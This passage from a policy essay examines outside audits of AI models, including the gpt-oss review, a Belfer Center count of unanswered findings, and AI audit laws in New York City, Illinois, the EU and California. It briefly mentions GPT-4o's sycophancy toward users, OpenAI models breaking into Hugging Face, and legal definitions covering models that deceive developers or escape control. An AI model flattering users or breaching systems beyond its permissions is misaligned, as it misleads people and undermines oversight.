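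The last disagreement could have affected the conclusion. Developers can still put filters on closed models, so comparing gpt-oss with those models could make its release look less significant than it was. OpenAI reported both comparisons, so readers could ignore the one they found unhelpful.

The review improved the evidence behind the irreversible decision to publish the weights, but the recommendations OpenAI described concerned its tests and paper, not the decision itself. The reviewers didn't repeat the experiments. Their work is best seen as a check on OpenAI's method, not as approval of the release. Even so, few companies have published such a clear list of the advice they rejected.

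### The Belfer Center's count

In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often companies across the field respond to outside findings, which individual cases can't show. Their Belfer Center study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

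| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a documented company response | 25 (14.0%) |
| Significant findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |

Casper and colleagues counted a finding as adverse only if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under the frontier companies' own frameworks. They set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

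To count as a documented response, a company's action had to meet several conditions:

- It was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.
- It was proportionate to the risk.
- The company had documented it in public.
- The company had explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Neither a general promise to take safety seriously nor a real fix that the company didn't disclose would count. The result is harder to dismiss because the hazards came from companies' own frameworks, so the companies had already said these dangers mattered. Those frameworks mostly leave out bias, so the 86% figure provides little evidence about it.

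Governments did not respond much more often. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, had influenced policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Does no documented response mean no response?

The 86% figure measures what companies have documented, not how many findings they ignored. The share of findings with a documented response equals the true response rate multiplied by the share of responses that companies document and credit. The study measured only the product, so many combinations of the two rates could produce the same result.

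| If companies document and credit this share of their responses | they really responded to this share of findings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

Companies may not credit an auditor for a fix because announcing it could reveal the weakness before every product has the fix, or could help someone sue. Engineers may also remove a fault when they retrain the model for other reasons, without knowing which outside report described it. METR reported that Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses a METR employee found in March 2026. That statement alone would not be enough under the study's rules, which require the company itself to document the fix.

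The sample may also leave out some successes. If AISI privately reports a fault and the developer fixes it before launch, the finding may never become public and so wouldn't be counted. Some findings may also never have reached the company, as Longpre and Appel warn. Such cases are failures of the reporting system, but they don't show that a company ignored a known danger.

The 14% can also overstate the effect of audits, because a company can credit an auditor for a change it had already planned, or announce a safeguard that doesn't work. It is therefore the share of findings that received a public, credited response, not the share of problems solved.

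Casper has argued for years that outside auditors need more access and influence, so he isn't a neutral observer. But the counting rules are clear enough for a critic to repeat the count. Researchers could also look beyond documents by choosing 50 of the 154 findings at random and repeating the original tests on current models. If 30 of the 50 faults had disappeared, that would show that companies had done something, whether or not the report had caused it. Raji and Buolamwini's repeat audit of face-analysis products measured change by retesting the products rather than relying on company announcements.

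Even if every company had quietly fixed every fault, the public would be unable to tell for 154 significant findings. A hospital choosing a model can't consider repairs it doesn't know about. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up. A simple version would require the company to respond to each significant finding by a fixed date, even if only to say that it had decided to accept the risk.

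### What has to go right

The argument that outside audits make releases more responsible depends on four premises:

1. The audit finds the problem.
2. It finds it while the company can still change the release.
3. The company believes the finding and considers it serious.
4. Someone has to act on it.

If any one of these four conditions fails, the audit may have no effect. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The system would then fail in most cases even though each part is fairly reliable.

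| Case | Did testers find the problem? | In time? | Did the company accept the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes, on misuse | Yes | Yes, and it judged the added risk small |
| DALL-E 2 | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but it rejected a ban on faces |
| GPT-4o | They noticed something wrong but didn't identify it | Yes | No, it gave more weight to user ratings |
| gpt-oss | They found weaknesses in the tests | Yes | It acted on half of the recommendations |
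| Hugging Face break-in | Outsiders investigated only afterwards | No | It had already begun to tighten security |

Outside counts of the images Grok generated came too late to protect the people in them, though the counts put pressure on X to change the product.

Nobody had measured sycophancy in GPT-4o before its release, so the testers could offer only an impression, which was easy to overrule. A score showing that the new version agreed with users far more often than the old one would have been much harder to dismiss. Better tests can therefore help convince decision-makers that a problem is real, as well as help find it.

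The fourth premise fails in every row, because no outside finding obliged OpenAI to do anything. When OpenAI did act, it did so voluntarily and often sensibly. That record gives some reassurance about easy changes, such as replacing an outdated virology test, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would do if a finding threatened its most important launch of the year. The pause in August 2026 shows that OpenAI can stop expensive work, but it came after its models had broken into another company.

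If the auditors find nothing serious, the company should normally release the model as planned, so an unchanged release doesn't necessarily mean the audit failed. An audit is valuable if a bad result would have changed the release. Outsiders can judge whether it would have only if the company says beforehand what it would count as a bad result.

### Do audits lend credibility to decisions already made?

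Some critics think evaluations do harm even when the evaluators are competent. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations leave outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. It also argues that evaluation organisations are less independent than they claim. A company can mention its famous evaluators in the launch announcement and give the impression that they approved.

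Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, accept that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from the companies they helped to evaluate. A reader who sees METR's name in a system card could easily overestimate how much of the testing outsiders did.

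Evaluators know that their participation can be mistaken for approval of a release. OpenAI stated in its GPT-4 system card that taking part in the red teaming was not an endorsement of the company's plans to deploy the model. That was honest, but a disclaimer deep in a long document does little to correct the impression left by a list of respected names.

The objection goes too far if it means that companies would release less without outside evaluations. Companies released models before such evaluations were common, and none of the three companies' frameworks requires an outsider's approval before launch. Without outside tests, the public would have mostly the companies' own results, and critics would lose much of their evidence. The Belfer Center could count unanswered findings in its study only because evaluators had published them.

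Developers, rather than outside auditors, can bear the burden of proof. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety once a model crosses certain thresholds, though it doesn't promise to meet that standard regardless of what its rivals do. An auditor can test such an argument and report that it fails without proving that the model would cause a disaster. METR did something similar in its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report.

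Dates and documents can help show whether an audit served mainly as publicity. A review that ended after the launch can't have influenced it, but one that ended a month before the launch might have, especially if the company had written down which results would stop the release. A company that names an evaluator in a launch announcement should also say there what the evaluator tested, when it reported, and which recommendations the company rejected.

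## What the law requires

Rules on outside scrutiny of AI differ mainly in what they require. New York City requires auditors to measure how hiring tools treat different groups, and Illinois will require them to check whether large AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluation of the models themselves. Some other laws only require developers to disclose how they manage risk, while others only create a way for a state to recognise qualified auditors.

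| Rule | Who must comply | Start | Outside audit | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools | July 2023 | Yearly, of outcomes by race and sex | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2028 for audits | Yearly, of compliance | No |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | August 2025 | Evaluation of models | Only if the European Commission steps in |
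| California SB 53 | Mainly the same companies as in Illinois | January 2026 | None | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly the same companies | January 2027 | None | No audit |
| California SB 813 | Bodies seeking state recognition as IVOs | By 2028 | Voluntary | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors, who must register | By 2029 | None | No audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that volunteer | Passed in May 2026 | Voluntary | No |

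### What New York City's auditors calculate

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law covers jobs tied to a New York City office, and only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement.

The law requires an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

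Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditors calculate the impact ratio for these tools from the share of each group that scores above the median. This method can hide a large gap in selection rates. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

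Missing data can also hide a gap. Auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's race or sex, so the ratios leave out people who didn't state it. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120 and the ratio 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, but the share was still 28% when they assumed the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

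The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers and different kinds of job. A tool might select 50 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for engineering jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. When the data are pooled, both groups have a selection rate of 40%, so the ratio is 1. A Stanford study found that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, as Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

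If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random number generator. Such an audit cannot show how the tool treats real people. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

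The city keeps no list of approved auditors, but no one who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool can audit it, wherever they work now. A former vendor employee who worked on the tool is therefore permanently barred from auditing it.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the rates and ratios for each group, the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. It doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though doing so might break other laws against discrimination.

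### Why so few employers posted audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, although much of it may fall outside the law.

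These counts don't show how many employers broke the law. When no posted audit can be found, the employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or may have put the audit somewhere hard to find. Two employers can use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output is the only factor considered, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

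Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published impact ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiffs.

The published audits are therefore probably a flattering sample. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because the earlier reports had about 30 ratios each, so a 4% failure rate meant about one ratio below 0.8 per report on average.

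### Enforcement in New York City

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants can rarely tell whether a tool screened them or whether the law covers it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement up to June of that year and called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main figures. City staff had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

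The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Employers may now take the law more seriously, but tougher enforcement can't fix the required calculation or force an employer to act on the result.

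Any consequence of a bad impact ratio has to come from other laws. In the United States, a hiring practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, calls civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated hiring. Burrows, who used to chair the federal agency that enforces it, warns that the Trump administration is attacking the rule on unequal effects. If the attack succeeds, bias audits will lose much of their legal force, because an impact ratio measures effects, not intent.

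### Illinois and the company's own promises

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but that neither final law included it. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that the Illinois law may begin a phase of regulation in which states verify companies' claims as well as require disclosure.

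The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out the audit in detail:

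1. The company chooses and pays a competent auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read it on site and take no copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.
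4. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

These terms meet some of the conditions in the evaluators' letter of September 2026, but they keep the main weakness of the old Gujarat system, in which a strict auditor could lose next year's contract. The bill also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

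A bigger limitation is that the auditor mostly checks whether a company kept its own promises. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of outside testing for each model and provides 150, while another promises testing "as appropriate" and provides 10. The auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company and might find none at the second. The law limits this problem by requiring every framework to address certain subjects, such as risk thresholds and the use of outside evaluators, but it doesn't say how strict the thresholds must be.

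A bad audit does not stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The bill forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, but the developer can meet that requirement by filing a form and paying a fee, without passing the audit.

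The law covers risks inside the company. Large developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the definition of such an incident is narrow. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify, even though a regulator would want such a warning.

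### Outside evaluation in Europe

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring an independent test of the model itself. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act.

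The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator without success. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce. The public may see only summaries of a company's framework and its report on the model, and only where publishing them helps manage the risk.

An evaluator working under the code can't block a launch, but its findings could lead to a binding decision because the AI Act lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. None of the American laws in the table links an audit to a similar power.

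### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law requires an independent audit, which is the main difference from Illinois. California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York allows 72 hours. Levi and colleagues report that the threshold for a catastrophic risk is 100 deaths or serious injuries in New York and 50 in California and Illinois.

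*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and gives public bodies some power to check the companies' claims.

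Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The first two decisions would also affect any later audit. A developer with revenue of $400 million could train a model as dangerous as a larger rival's yet escape the strictest duties. An auditor could hardly check a framework that only promises to take risk seriously, so the framework would need specific commitments, such as running a named test before every launch.

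The Carnegie report also recommends that California strengthen its supply of evaluators and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The "verify" half of the "trust but verify" approach seems weaker at present, because officials who doubt a company's framework have no auditor's report to consult. Two contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, another sign of how small this field is.

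### Recognising auditors

Other new laws deal with who is fit to do an audit. Under California's SB 813, which Kalkar and colleagues list as enacted in September 2026, an organisation can earn state designation as an IVO by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to hire one. AB 1405, passed alongside it, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Customers will be able to use the register to identify auditors, but not necessarily to judge their competence.

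Connecticut's pilot lets the state select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Assessment is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, which could attract companies that expect to be sued. The quality of the IVOs matters because a lenient one could help a careless company in court.

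Two other states have taken smaller steps. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be useful, and an Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

### A federal bill and a White House pledge

Congress has not passed a similar law. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months. IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would check whether the companies were reducing catastrophic risks. The bill would go further than Illinois's law by having the government decide who is qualified to do the assessments.

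An earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposed assessments twice a year. It would override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would make it safer for IVOs to criticise rich companies, but it would also protect careless IVOs.

If Congress passes a law, the Illinois bill allows a developer to comply by following a federal rule instead of the state's own requirements, provided the state has designated that rule and it requires audits that are at least roughly as strict.

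The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains pledges by companies, not legal duties. OpenAI counts its limited November programme of embedded assessments as fulfilling its own pledges. A company that falls short of such a pledge may be embarrassed, but it doesn't face the fines that Illinois can seek for a missing audit.

### Bias in one set of laws, catastrophe in another

Illinois addresses AI discrimination in employment and catastrophic AI risk in separate laws. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). SB 315 covers only catastrophic risk. If a frontier model led employers to reject women unfairly, the employers could be liable under the Human Rights Act, but SB 315 would not require the developer's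 auditor to look for the bias.

SB 315 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Discrimination isn't on the list, so a biased model that cost applicants $2 billion in wages would not meet the definition.

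Much ordinary misuse also falls outside the definition. Grok's users made millions of sexualised images, but these laws would not treat that as a catastrophe. Phishing emails written with a chatbot would not qualify either, because the fraudster would be directing the crime personally and would almost certainly steal less than $1 billion.

There are good reasons to give the worst dangers their own law. A rejected job applicant can at least in principle sue, but the harm from an epidemic is irreversible. Discrimination was already illegal, but no earlier law required developers to check whether their models could help someone build a weapon. Only the developer can test a new model for dangerous abilities before anyone else has it, whereas bias in hiring depends heavily on how an employer uses the model. A narrow law is probably also easier to pass.

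The Illinois definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss its chatbot's advice on making a weapon by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

Kalkar and colleagues object that the focus on catastrophe mainly serves developers. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know how a tool behaves in their own work, which an audit of a developer's catastrophic-risk framework won't show.

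This criticism is strongest for harms that neither kind of law covers well. If a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men, Local Law 144 doesn't apply because no employer has screened anyone, and laws on catastrophic risk don't cover the advice either. Existing civil rights law also gives less protection than it appears to, because people can't sue over a pattern of bias they don't know about.

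Kalkar and colleagues would decide which systems need an independent audit by asking how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether they could contest a decision. A hiring tool used by hundreds of employers could need an audit on those grounds even if it threatened no one's life.

They would also require developers to share information with the auditors of products built on their models. New York City's law has no such requirement. It applies to employers, who mostly lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues found that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, with protection for trade secrets. A similar requirement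 for hiring-tool vendors would help an auditor who finds a low impact ratio work out the cause.
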